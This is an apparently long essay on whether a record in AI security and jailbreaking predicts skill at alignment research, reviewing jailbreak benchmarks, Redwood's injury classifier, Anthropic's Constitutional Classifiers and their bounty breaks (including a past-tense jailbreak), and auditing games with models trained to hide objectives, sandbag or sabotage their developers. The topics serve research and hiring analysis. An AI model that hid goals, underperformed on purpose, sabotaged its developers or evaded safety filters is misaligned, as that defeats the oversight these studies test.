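Research on jailbreaks shows what can happen when success is easy to count. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post on ICLR Blogposts, Rando complains that the subject has become a new version of ImageNet, the contest in which teams competed to label a fixed set of photographs more accurately. He says a typical paper takes models already known to be vulnerable to an attack and shows that a variant works 5% more often. Researchers already know that role-play can get past a model's training, so one more fictional scenario teaches them nothing. He points out that people testing new defences still use GCG, an early automated attack, rather than its slightly improved successors.

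He wants researchers to break defences that are supposed to be robust, find new kinds of weakness, or study new kinds of system, such as agents. This matters to an outsider reading a CV, because success rates don't show whether ten successful jailbreaks are ten discoveries or ten variations on one.

Rando later added objections from colleagues. One was that researchers judge their own work poorly and will each think theirs is the paper worth writing. He accepts this and suggests asking colleagues and outside reviewers early. Another was that even incremental papers bring people into the field and build knowledge that may lead to a breakthrough. He largely agrees, but would rather newcomers learned on more promising problems. This second objection is quite a good one for a funder, because a paper can add almost nothing to the subject and still show that a newcomer can do the work.

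The third objection was that systems really are getting harder to break. Rando thinks most of this progress comes from companies surrounding their models with other components that outsiders can't inspect. These components protect users, but they make it harder to tell whether anyone understands the underlying problem better. A funder who rewarded a drop in successful attacks might be paying for extra filters rather than better understanding.

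Schwinn and colleagues blame a similar fixation on scores for a decade of failed defences against adversarial examples. Researchers tried to improve their benchmark numbers without testing rigorously, and others then broke most of the defences, often with attacks that already existed when the defence came out. Schwinn and colleagues propose measuring simpler things. For example, a company could train a model to reveal a secret key only in response to one hidden input, and researchers could test whether their attacks extract the key. They wouldn't need to argue about what counts as harmful, and they would know in advance that a successful attack exists.

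They also want public leaderboards, which sounds like the contest that Rando dislikes. The disagreement is partly about what the scores are for. A shared test is useful for exposing methods that don't work, but much less useful once researchers aim to come top. Schwinn and colleagues admit that simple tests can create a false sense of security. Image defences that withstood tiny changes to pixels have failed against simple changes of colour. People also got past most leading chatbots by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed.

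### What funders gain by demanding demonstrations

A funder who ignored demonstrations would probably choose by reputation, references and how well the proposal was written. The Dutch results suggest that a reputation can begin with a lucky grant. Someone who knows nobody in the field can't easily get a famous researcher to recommend them, but they can show that they broke a safeguard. Demonstrations also stop bad ideas from surviving on argument alone, as happened when many published defences failed under proper attack.

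Even *AGI Ruin* says, in item 13, that researchers who foresee a problem with superintelligence could try to produce it in a weaker system and study it there. This would help to the extent that they foresaw all the dangerous problems, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked later. Yudkowsky doubts that they can do all this. Still, security researchers are good at making systems fail on purpose. A funder who asked for demonstrations like the simulated project in which Gemini secretly sabotaged its own team's work would be rewarding something closer to alignment than another role-play jailbreak.

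In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) advise governments and foundations on funding alignment. They worry that some alignment work will make people think AI systems are safer than they are, and they want researchers to say whether a method will still help when systems become more capable. A funder could ask this of every applicant with a working defence. Even if the funder couldn't easily check the answers, it could easily tell which applicants had never thought about the question.

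They also argue that public-interest funders should favour work that reduces large-scale risks over work that mainly makes AI more useful, because companies already pay for the second kind. Jailbreak defence is hard to classify because it can reduce the risk that someone uses a model to make a weapon, but companies also want it for their own products. A foundation that funds it may only be saving those companies money.

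### What alignment funders ask for now

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, did not require security experience. It encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics, and said many researchers had recently moved into safety and done impactful work. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest. For small grants, the foundation expected to decide after a fuller plan and a short video call.

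Security did count heavily in the choice of topics. The call listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, four of them in adversarial machine learning, where one team tries to make a system safe and another tries to break it. One of the four was jailbreaks, but new ways to get a chatbot to explain napalm would not have been enough. Open Philanthropy mainly wanted new ways to make an AI agent competently pursue something its developers had clearly tried to prevent, especially through inputs that might turn up in ordinary use.

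Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for three areas: designing more transparent models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Results in the last two are about as hard to check as any in alignment research, and Yudkowsky could fairly cite them in support of item 38. Open Philanthropy also says in its call that making superintelligence safe seems to need fundamental research. But a funder has good reason to be cautious about work it can't easily evaluate, and Open Philanthropy acknowledges that its list favours areas its evaluators know. Difficulty in checking results also can't be the only reason for the higher bar, since people can build a more transparent model and test it.

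UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offered grants of up to £1 million, from a fund that UK AISI puts at over £27 million. The programme has closed to applications, and the institute thinks it probably won't run a similar one in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* challenged researchers to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they try to, which is close to ordinary security work, and to design systems that don't try in the first place.

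ResearchConnect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists information theory and cryptography first among the project's research priorities. The list runs from the most theoretical fields to the most empirical, so its order doesn't show which mattered most. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says that the institute deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Cryptography was included as a source of ideas, alongside fields such as economic theory, and a cryptographer who had never broken a cipher might have had plenty to offer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says that funding decisions take into account the amount requested, the project's length, the type of organisation and the equipment needed. These factors don't include a track record, although the institute also assessed the applications themselves in two stages.

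Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, accepted proposals from individuals and teams anywhere in the world for its 2026 programme on trustworthy AI, with some grants of more than $5 million. The listing *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* names research, academia, software engineering and an understanding of AI governance as the relevant skills, but not security.

The clearest request for security experience comes from the team at the institute that stress-tests models' alignment. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* describes fellowships with this team and asks for "hands-on experience in machine learning and AI security". MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors. Fellows on this team have to start attacking models almost at once, so an applicant's past attacks are examples of the work they would do. Developing a new theory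 of alignment is a different kind of work, and for grants in that area the institute asked for cryptographers' ideas.

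## What happened when the same people worked on both?

Studies of salespeople and grant applicants provide only indirect evidence of how well skill in security carries over to alignment. A few people have worked on both, and their experience is the closest thing to direct evidence. Some were alignment researchers who took on an adversarial problem they could test immediately. Others became known for security or robustness research, which tries to keep models accurate when someone tampers with their inputs, and then took safety jobs at AI companies.

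### Keeping injuries out of stories

In mid-2021 Redwood Research, a new alignment organisation in California, chose its first experimental project, which was to build an AI system that could continue fan fiction without any character ever being injured. The injuries stood in for real disasters. Being safe on average isn't enough for a powerful system that makes millions of decisions if one bad decision could be catastrophic. Paul Christiano, who proposed the project, had already co-written a 2018 paper on adversarial examples with Carlini, Goodfellow and others.

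*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which one language model read three sentences of a story and suggested a fourth. A classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories, then estimated the chance that someone was injured in the new sentence. If the estimate was too high, the first model generated another sentence.

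The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 passages that contractors had labelled. In each of three rounds, they collected passages describing injuries that the classifier had missed and retrained it on them. This is called adversarial training, and most earlier work on it dealt with images. Ziegler and colleagues cite papers by Aleksander Madry and Zico Kolter on defending image models. Both men later took safety roles at OpenAI.

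They set the classifier to reject any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. At that setting it wrongly rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, but this did little damage because the first model could generate replacements. Readers liked the filtered stories almost exactly as much as the unfiltered ones. In a test on about 100,000 new passages, the classifier missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. A version without any adversarial training also missed two, so this test didn't show that adversarial training helped.

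The training did make the classifier harder to attack. Contractors using a software tool needed 26 minutes on average to write an injury that the classifier missed, up from 13 minutes before the training. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

In May 2022 Redwood Research presented all this as progress towards methods that might substantially reduce the risk of a model only pretending to share its makers' goals. Readers objected that the results didn't justify the tone. That September, Redwood's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* agreed and said, "We regret giving a misleading impression of how much we accomplished." Redwood had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. One researcher had taken about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the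 classifier put the chance that it contained an injury at 0.10%.

Redwood Research also suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style. The contractors had mostly written borderline injuries, because Redwood had told them to get the estimate as low as possible, so the classifier had few blatant ones to learn from.

Redwood's most useful conclusion for an outsider is that a better classifier might not have taught it much about alignment. The classifier often failed because it didn't recognize that someone had been hurt. A bigger model would have recognized more injuries and scored better, without anyone learning how to make a model avoid harm that it can fully recognize. Redwood wanted its next tasks to be ones where a model could cause a disaster only if it was capable enough to do so deliberately. So if the project had succeeded, the reason could have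 been a more capable model rather than the researchers' skill at alignment.

Critics later called the failure predictable because so many attempts to defend image models had already failed. One reply was that judging research this way would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years. Both points are fair, so the failure is weak evidence about the competence of Redwood's researchers.

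Buck Shlegeris, who helped run the project, is harsher about it now. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, he says the project went "surprisingly badly" and had little influence. He wishes Redwood had started with a one-month project in which failure would have been acceptable. He also says Redwood felt pressure to look strong and competent because it was competing with Anthropic for staff.

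Redwood then spent about a year on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Shlegeris considers that decision a mistake too. Redwood next turned to AI control, the design of safeguards that work even if the model is trying to get round them. Britain's AI Security Institute now funds research with the same aim. An outsider who dismissed Redwood in 2022 would have missed work that others went on to use, although their use of it doesn't show that the work is correct.

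### Constitutional Classifiers

Shlegeris calls the injury project "bizarrely similar" to recent research on filters that catch jailbreaks. Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team built such filters, called Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists several well-known alignment researchers as authors, including Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence. Leike and three of his co-authors had read drafts of Redwood's paper on the injury project. But when Shlegeris asked one of the three, Ethan Perez, whether that paper had helped with the classifiers, Perez said it hadn't had much influence.

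Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of rules about what its model Claude may discuss. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. The researchers then use Claude to generate many permitted and forbidden requests and answers, and train classifiers on them. One classifier checks the user's messages, and another checks Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

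The team was mainly worried about a universal jailbreak. The table shows how three versions did when people outside the team attacked them.

| Version | Testing | Universal jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 183 active testers, over 3,000 hours | None |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One, plus a borderline case |
| Successor, January 2026 | About 1,700 hours | None |

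The hours are estimates. Sharma and colleagues based the prototype's figure on usage logs and testers' own reports, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Testers had an incentive to try because they could win up to $15,000.

The prototype was impractical despite its record, because it refused too many harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an improved version let through 4.4% of a set of computer-generated jailbreaks, compared with 86% for Claude alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

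In the public challenge, the classifiers held for five days. Over the next two days, four entrants got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had used a single, universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000. It noted that the challenge was easier than a real attack, because an automatic grader gave entrants feedback and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week. Still, Anthropic had reported on 3 February that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, and ten days later it reported one. The first report was accurate about the prototype but a poor guide to how a usable version would fare against more attackers.

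*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A probe that uses little compute monitors Claude's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a classifier that examines both sides of the exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says the probe builds on the company's interpretability research and the whole system adds only about 1% to running costs.

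This is a small example of the link that Nguyen found between reactors and physics. Many researchers study interpretability because they hope to read a model's goals, but outsiders can't easily judge their progress. This security system relies on their methods and works better as a result, which is some evidence that they can detect something real inside a model. But recognising that a conversation is about chemical weapons falls far short of recognising that a model intends to deceive its makers.

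The successor is probably stronger than the previous generation, but the number of weaknesses found doesn't prove it on its own. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the successor, compared with 13 in about 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. If the two systems had been equally weak, testers would still have found one weakness or none in the successor about 12% of the time.

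Anthropic reports that the successor refuses 0.05% of requests, an 87% drop from the original system. However, Cunningham and colleagues give the previous generation's rate as 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Anthropic had presumably made the older system less strict since its first report.

Cunningham and colleagues also mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, with a lot of effort and some automated tools. Paid testers had found none in that version.

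The paper does help outsiders work out whom to credit. It lists who led the work on the probe and on the classifiers, and who attacked them. The 2025 paper has 42 authors, so an outsider could learn very little about someone's role from "built Constitutional Classifiers" on a CV.

Anthropic has kept testing and using the classifiers. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another round of attacks on them in May 2025, this time with Claude Opus 4. But the company doesn't regard the problem as solved. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological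 weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

The classifiers would block the same answers whatever Claude wanted, so none of this required anyone to give Claude the right goals. Sharma and colleagues suggest that new rules could adapt the method to threats from a misaligned model, citing a 2023 paper led by Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt. If Anthropic used the classifiers that way, the people who built them would be working on AI control with largely the same tools, which would be a fairly direct test of whether their skill carries over.

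### From robustness research to safety jobs

Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT, is best known for training image models to withstand adversarial examples. In October 2023 OpenAI put him in charge of Preparedness, a new team to measure whether OpenAI's models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon, among other dangers. That December the company published the first version of the team's framework, which set out how much risk a model could pose before OpenAI would hold it back. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning and said he would continue to work on safety. Companies reassign people for many reasons, so the move is not evidence about how well he did the job.

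Zico Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He has worked on defences backed by mathematical proof and helped develop GCG, the automated jailbreak attack. When OpenAI appointed him to its board in August 2024, it presented him as an expert in safety, alignment and robustness, as if the three belonged together. He became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay the release of a model, and still held that position when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Gray Swan, a company he co-founded, was one of the outside groups that Anthropic thanked for attacking prototypes of its classifiers.

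Kolter's committee has to recognise good safety work, which is a different task from producing it. Having seen defences fail should help him question claims that a model is safe. But the committee deliberates in private, so outsiders can't check its judgements against what happened later.

Of these moves, Nicholas Carlini's required his employer to assume the least. Carlini (2025) explained in *Career Update* that he left Google DeepMind after seven years to spend a year at Anthropic continuing his research on adversarial machine learning, so Anthropic didn't have to assume that his skill would transfer to other work. The programmer Simon Willison, in a post also called *Career Update*, attributes the move partly to Carlini's frustration at how hard it had become to publish at DeepMind.

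Carlini seems to have stayed at Anthropic longer than he planned. In 2026 Willison noted a report that Carlini was among the Anthropic staff meeting the US Commerce Department during a dispute over export controls on the company's models. Carlini still does some of the same work as before, such as attacking 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, but his interests have widened. MATS's *Nicholas Carlini*, a page for people seeking a mentor, lists him under AI control, scheming and deception, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it. These are alignment topics, and he had once disclaimed expertise in alignment. Anthropic and MATS evidently think he can now guide newcomers in these topics.

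### What employers ask for

Job advertisements show what companies look for when they have no famous candidate in mind. When OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness in December 2025, it asked for deep expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a neighbouring field. Anthropic's advertisements for its alignment science team have asked for experience in software or machine learning research and some familiarity with safety research, which a security specialist might not have.

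Employers seem to want a security record most when the job involves attacking systems or measuring how dangerous they are. For alignment research more broadly, employers appear to put more weight on machine learning skill.

Anthropic has recently acted on that view. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment projects. They come from the teams that train its models and run them efficiently, so their records are in making AI more capable. It is too early to know how they will do. If Anthropic tracked their results alongside those of colleagues from security, it could compare the two backgrounds, which nobody has yet been able to do.

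### The cases that nobody sees

Two research projects and three careers are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a fair sample. Madry, Kolter and Carlini attracted attention because they were already outstanding. A good but little-known security engineer who tried alignment, made no progress and left after six months would probably not have written about it. Outsiders also don't hear about the security specialists whom AI companies turned down. Redwood's failure is known mainly because Redwood chose to publish it.

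There is also nobody to compare these people with. To learn whether Carlini's years of breaking defences make him better at studying deception in models, we would want to see how an equally able researcher without that experience did in the same job.

The most basic difficulty is that people in the field disagree about what good alignment work is. Anthropic could count the hours testers needed to break its classifiers, and Redwood could count the injuries its own classifier missed, but both were measuring resistance to attack. Someone who thinks today's experiments are weak evidence about superintelligence could accept all of those numbers and still doubt that anyone involved had shown competence in alignment.

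## How far should a security record move an outsider's judgement?

Nobody has enough cases to measure how strongly a security record indicates competence in alignment. An outsider can still calculate how strong that evidence would be under certain assumptions, and see which assumptions matter most. Most of the numbers have to be invented, so they are illustrations rather than estimates.

### One success among 10,000 candidates

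Goldman weighed an expert's belief using what statisticians call the likelihood ratio, and his method works for any kind of evidence. For a security success, the ratio is the share of strong alignment candidates who have had one divided by the share of other candidates who have.

Suppose 5% of candidates are strong at alignment, and 10% of the strong candidates and 3% of the rest have a security success. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3. It raises the odds that a candidate is strong from 5:95 to about 16.7:95, which is a probability of about 15%. The lack of a success has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 97, or about 0.93, and lowers the probability only from 5% to 4.7%.

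Success is rare in both groups, so most strong candidates don't have one, and lacking one is very weak evidence against a candidate. The large rise in our estimates of the few who succeed has to balance the tiny fall in our estimates of everyone else. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states the general rule that the average of the beliefs you might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal your current belief.

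Success may be rare partly because few people have tried. Suppose 90% of strong candidates and 27% of the rest could break a particular safeguard, but only one in nine people in each group has tried. Then the same 10% and 3% would have broken it. The table compares this with what would happen if an employer had all 10,000 candidates try.

| Illustrative group | Strong at alignment | Not strong | Share who are strong |
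|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| One in nine tried: success | 50 | 285 | 15% |
| One in nine tried: no success | 450 | 9,215 | 4.7% |
| Everyone tried: success | 450 | 2,565 | 15% |
| Everyone tried: no success | 50 | 6,935 | 0.7% |

A success is equally strong evidence in both cases, but the lack of one becomes strong evidence against a candidate once everyone has tried. An employer who reads only CVs would need to hire about seven people with a success, or 20 chosen at random, to expect one strong researcher. But an employer who hired only people with a success would overlook 450 of the 500 strong candidates.

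The starting probability matters too. If an employer already gives a candidate a 30% chance of being strong, based on interviews and papers, a likelihood ratio of 3.3 raises that to 59%. But the ratio may be smaller among people who interview well, since interviews and security records provide some of the same evidence.

### Reading a gap in a CV

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* compares weak evidence of this kind to gaps in the fossil record. Fossils rarely form, so the lack of one is weak evidence that an animal never existed.

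The same essay discusses Earl Warren, a Californian politician who told a congressional hearing in 1942 that the lack of sabotage by Japanese-Americans was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested they were waiting. If sabotage would have been evidence of a plot, its absence had to be at least slight evidence against one. Admirers of an unproven alignment theorist can make the same mistake by saying that a real genius wouldn't waste time on jailbreaks. If never having found a jailbreak were evidence of ability, having found one would be evidence against it, and few employers would accept that.

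The difficulty of what the person tried also matters. Huang points out that a top scientist who is interested only in extremely difficult questions may have a worse track record than a less able colleague. Failing to break a safeguard that nobody has broken should count against an applicant much less than failing to break one that half the applicants can.

Some scientists draw conclusions from missing evidence even when they had little chance of finding any. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, defends this practice in the sciences of the distant past, because missing evidence gives researchers a reason to investigate related hypotheses. An employer who sees a gap in a CV could likewise ask whether the candidate never tried security work, tried and failed, or did confidential work. The employer may learn much more from the answer than from the gap.

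### From a strong record to alignment skill

Real security records range from weak to strong, so a correlation can describe them better than a yes or no. Let q be the correlation between a person's record and their security skill, and r the correlation between security skill and alignment skill. If the record is related to alignment skill only through security skill, the correlation between the record and alignment skill is q × r.

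Take someone whose record is two standard deviations above average, which puts it in about the top 2%. Suppose that q is 0.6 and that all three quantities follow bell curves. The calculation has four steps:

1. The person's expected security skill is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. It is lower than 2 because an outstanding record usually owes something to luck or colleagues.
2. Their expected alignment skill is r × 1.2. If r is 0.3, that is 0.36.
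3. People with this record still differ in alignment skill, with a standard deviation of √(1 − (qr)²). If r is 0.3, that is 0.98.
4. The top 5% at alignment starts 1.645 standard deviations above average. The gap is 1.645 − 0.36 = 1.285, and dividing it by 0.98 gives 1.31. About 10% of a bell curve lies beyond that point.

The table gives the result for three illustrative values of r.

| r | Record's correlation with alignment skill (qr) | Expected alignment skill | Chance of being in the top 5% |
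|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 19% |

So even with a very generous r, an excellent record leaves an 81% chance that the person is outside the top 5%. The 0.42 in the last row happens to equal Sackett and colleagues' estimate for structured interviews, the best ordinary hiring measure. A record in one field is unlikely to predict work in another as well as a structured interview predicts performance in the job it was designed for.

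Even if an employer could measure security skill perfectly (q = 1), the chance would still be only 14% when r is 0.3, up from 10%, and 37% when r is 0.7, up from 19%. For a record of published defences, q could easily be lower than 0.6, because so many of them fail when other people attack them. If q were 0.3, the chance would be only 11% even with r at 0.7.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the record is related to alignment only through security skill. Mathematicians can treat a correlation as the cosine of an angle, and the formula for angles in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) then gives the full correlation as

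qr + √(1 − q²) × √(1 − r²) × p

Here p is the correlation between record and alignment skill among people with equal security skill. The simple model sets p to zero. If p could be anything, the full correlation could lie anywhere from −0.15 to 0.99 when q is 0.6 and r is 0.7. According to *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least*, even its sign is certain only if q² + r² exceeds 1, and here the sum is 0.85.

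A contributor to *When is correlation transitive* considers the simple product useful only when one knows nothing else about how the three things are related, which is rarely the case. Persistence, for example, probably helps someone build a record and do alignment research even if it adds nothing to their security skill, which would make p positive. If p were 0.2 and r were 0.3, the chance of being in the top 5% would be 15% instead of 10%. But an employer who has already given the candidate credit for persistence shouldn't count it again. And p could be negative if people build impressive records by spending years on security that they could have spent learning about alignment.

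### Why security stars can look worse than their colleagues

Checking whether the employees with the strongest security records do better alignment work can mislead an employer, because it leaves out everyone who wasn't hired. Comparing promoted salespeople can mislead in the same way, because it leaves out those who weren't promoted.

Suppose r is 0.3 among all applicants, and an employer who can see both skills hires the 10% with the highest total. Among those hired, the correlation is −0.52. If r were 0.7, the correlation among those hired would be about zero, so the employer might conclude that two closely related skills were unrelated.

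Peter Norvig, a senior researcher at Google, reported that success in programming contests was associated with worse job performance there. *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good* (2015) showed with simulated applicants that this could happen even if contest skill helps. Among those hired, the correlation was almost 0.2 when the simulated employer gave contests the right weight, but it turned negative when the employer gave them too much.

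In *No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers*, Furrow (2017) argues that Google had given contests too much weight in hiring. Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's contest, Code Jam, had got an internship at Google after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good Code Jam result and no experience. Furrow compares the policy to filling half a basketball team with the country's highest jumpers. Jumping is useful in basketball, but they would be the team's worst players. Google's analysis also recorded only whether people had entered contests, so the winner of a major one counted the same as someone who lost a regional round. Norvig later said the correlation had disappeared when Google collected more data.

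Competition between employers can make the pattern stronger. *How to hire smarter than the market* (2020) adds that the people who are best at everything can work wherever they like, so most employers never get to hire them. A small alignment organisation may lose anyone outstanding at both skills to a large AI company, which would sharpen the trade-off among the people it can hire. The article advises looking for people who lack whatever other employers overvalue. This would favour candidates with modest security records if AI companies overvalue impressive ones, but nobody has shown that they do.

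A similar dispute concerns elite performers. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, reviewed data on 34,839 top scientists, musicians, athletes and chess players. Among people at the highest adult levels, those who did best had tended to do worse when young. Michel Nivard, a researcher quoted in *Selektions bias* (2025), replied that selection would produce such a reversal even if early success helps. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this possibility with simulations and with data from chess and athletics. The finding is therefore poor evidence that early success is a bad sign, though selection may not explain all of it.

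Some of the review's other figures also count less against track records than they seem to. Of athletes who competed internationally as juniors, 82% never did so as adults, and 72% of those who did so as adults had not done so as juniors. But the remaining 18% is a far higher success rate than junior athletes in general can expect, so early success in sport is a strong positive sign. The same could be true of security records, although alignment differs from security more than adult sport differs from junior sport.

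### When a whole field fails

A field may fail because its people are weak or because its problem is hard. Suppose an outsider thinks a field is equally likely to be strong or weak, and its problem equally likely to be hard or tractable. The table gives made-up probabilities that the field will still not have solved its problem after ten years.

| | Hard problem | Tractable problem |
|---|---|---|
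| Strong field | 95% | 20% |
| Weak field | 99% | 70% |

If the field fails, the probability that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 68%, and the probability that the field is strong falls from 50% to 40%. If the outsider already knew that the problem was hard, the probability that the field is strong would fall only to 49%, because almost any field would have failed. If the outsider knew that the problem was tractable, that probability would fall to 22%.

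The problem of adversarial examples looks hard, since the people who have failed to solve it include some with excellent records on other problems. Their failure is therefore a poor reason to think badly of them.

Slow progress in alignment itself is harder to interpret, because researchers disagree about how hard the problem is. *How hard a problem is alignment* attempts an answer and then asks readers to argue against it. The table also leaves out some explanations. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a 2023 essay, blames a shortage of people and counts about seven researchers on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, in a company of about 400. *The Field of AI Alignment* instead blames "streetlighting", which means working where progress is easy to see instead of where the real problem lies, though it mostly takes for granted that this has happened. If either explanation is right, able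 people could have failed at a tractable problem because there were too few of them or because they worked on something else. An employer would then have little reason to mark down an individual for having belonged to the field.

### Could a strong candidate always show something smaller?

In a LessWrong discussion, a sceptic argued that a person able to make a significant contribution to alignment could probably also make a smaller one that was easier for others to assess. This rule is attractive to anyone who has many unsolicited theories to read. The person being challenged listed credentials that included a doctorate in computer science, several patents and a senior job at an AI company, and the sceptic admitted that this was more than they had expected.

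The argument is about what people could do, but an outsider sees only what they have done. In the first illustration, 90% of strong candidates could break the safeguard, so the argument is nearly right about them. But only 10% have broken it, because most never tried, so a CV without a break lowers the probability that the candidate is strong only to 4.7%. The outsider can draw the much stronger conclusion only if they know that the candidate tried, or had a good reason to try.

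The sceptic's rule works better if it accepts any legible achievement, including a doctorate, a proof or a useful program, because nearly every strong candidate should then have one. Suppose that 95% of strong candidates and 60% of the rest have one. Lacking any would lower the probability that someone is a strong candidate from 5% to 0.7%, while having one would raise it only to 8%. The broad rule is therefore useful for deciding whose theories to leave unread, but the doctorate and patents were weak evidence that this person's theory was any good. Fewer people have a security success, so it is better evidence that someone is a strong candidate, but lacking one is a much weaker reason to rule someone out.

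Even the broad rule can fail for people at the start of their careers. The sceptic cited Einstein as having earned a doctorate in physics before his great discoveries, then corrected themselves, because he did both at about the same time. In the spring of 1905 he had written his paper on the quantum nature of light but did not yet have the doctorate.

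## Which tests come closer to alignment itself?

In some tests, a person has to find or fix misbehaviour in a model, or make a judgement about AI that others can check later, so these tests rely less than a security record does on skill carrying over to alignment.

### Finding a flaw that someone planted

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another group tries to find it. The first group knows what the flaw is, so the second group's findings can be checked against a known answer, which most alignment research lacks.

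The best-known game is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published in 2025. They trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, and to keep this aim secret. Four teams investigated without knowing what was wrong. Three found the hidden aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench*. Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages. An outsider comparing two auditors would therefore need to know what access each had.

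A later game at Britain's AI Security Institute went badly for the auditors. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which "sandbagged", meaning they did worse on some tests than they could have. The people who trained the models also gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to arouse false suspicion. The auditors had 160 person-hours and classified only one model correctly. They missed one sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they caught the sandbagger they had missed but still got only two of the five right, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

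Including harmless models makes the game a much better test, because otherwise auditors could win by always reporting a flaw. Taylor and colleagues also required auditors to support each accusation with evidence that a referee rated at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. This requirement makes a lucky guess less useful and shows how the auditors think. *Evaluating expertise*, an essay on choosing whom to believe, recommends examining how someone thinks because it helps estimate how far their expertise generalises.

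Auditing worked better in an easier game. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An AI auditing agent called Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models. A researcher who does similar audits of Anthropic's real models then had two hours to reach a verdict, and judged all five correctly. Petri's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them.

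Someone who tossed a coin for each model would get all five right in one game out of 32. A skilled auditor who is right about each model 80% of the time would do so in about one game out of three. One perfect game should therefore multiply the odds that an auditor is skilled, as opposed to guessing, by about ten. But it would only show skill at catching saboteurs that don't hide, which is much easier than the problem alignment researchers worry about most.

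### When AI agents do the auditing

People can't play the same game again once they know the answer, so an employer would need new models for each group of candidates, but AI agents can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

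Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 56 models, each with one of 14 planted flaws, such as giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. Their agent could make ten guesses about each model. It found the flaw 35.5% of the time by chatting, and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second model to write a wide range of prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest training method and 22.2% for the hardest.

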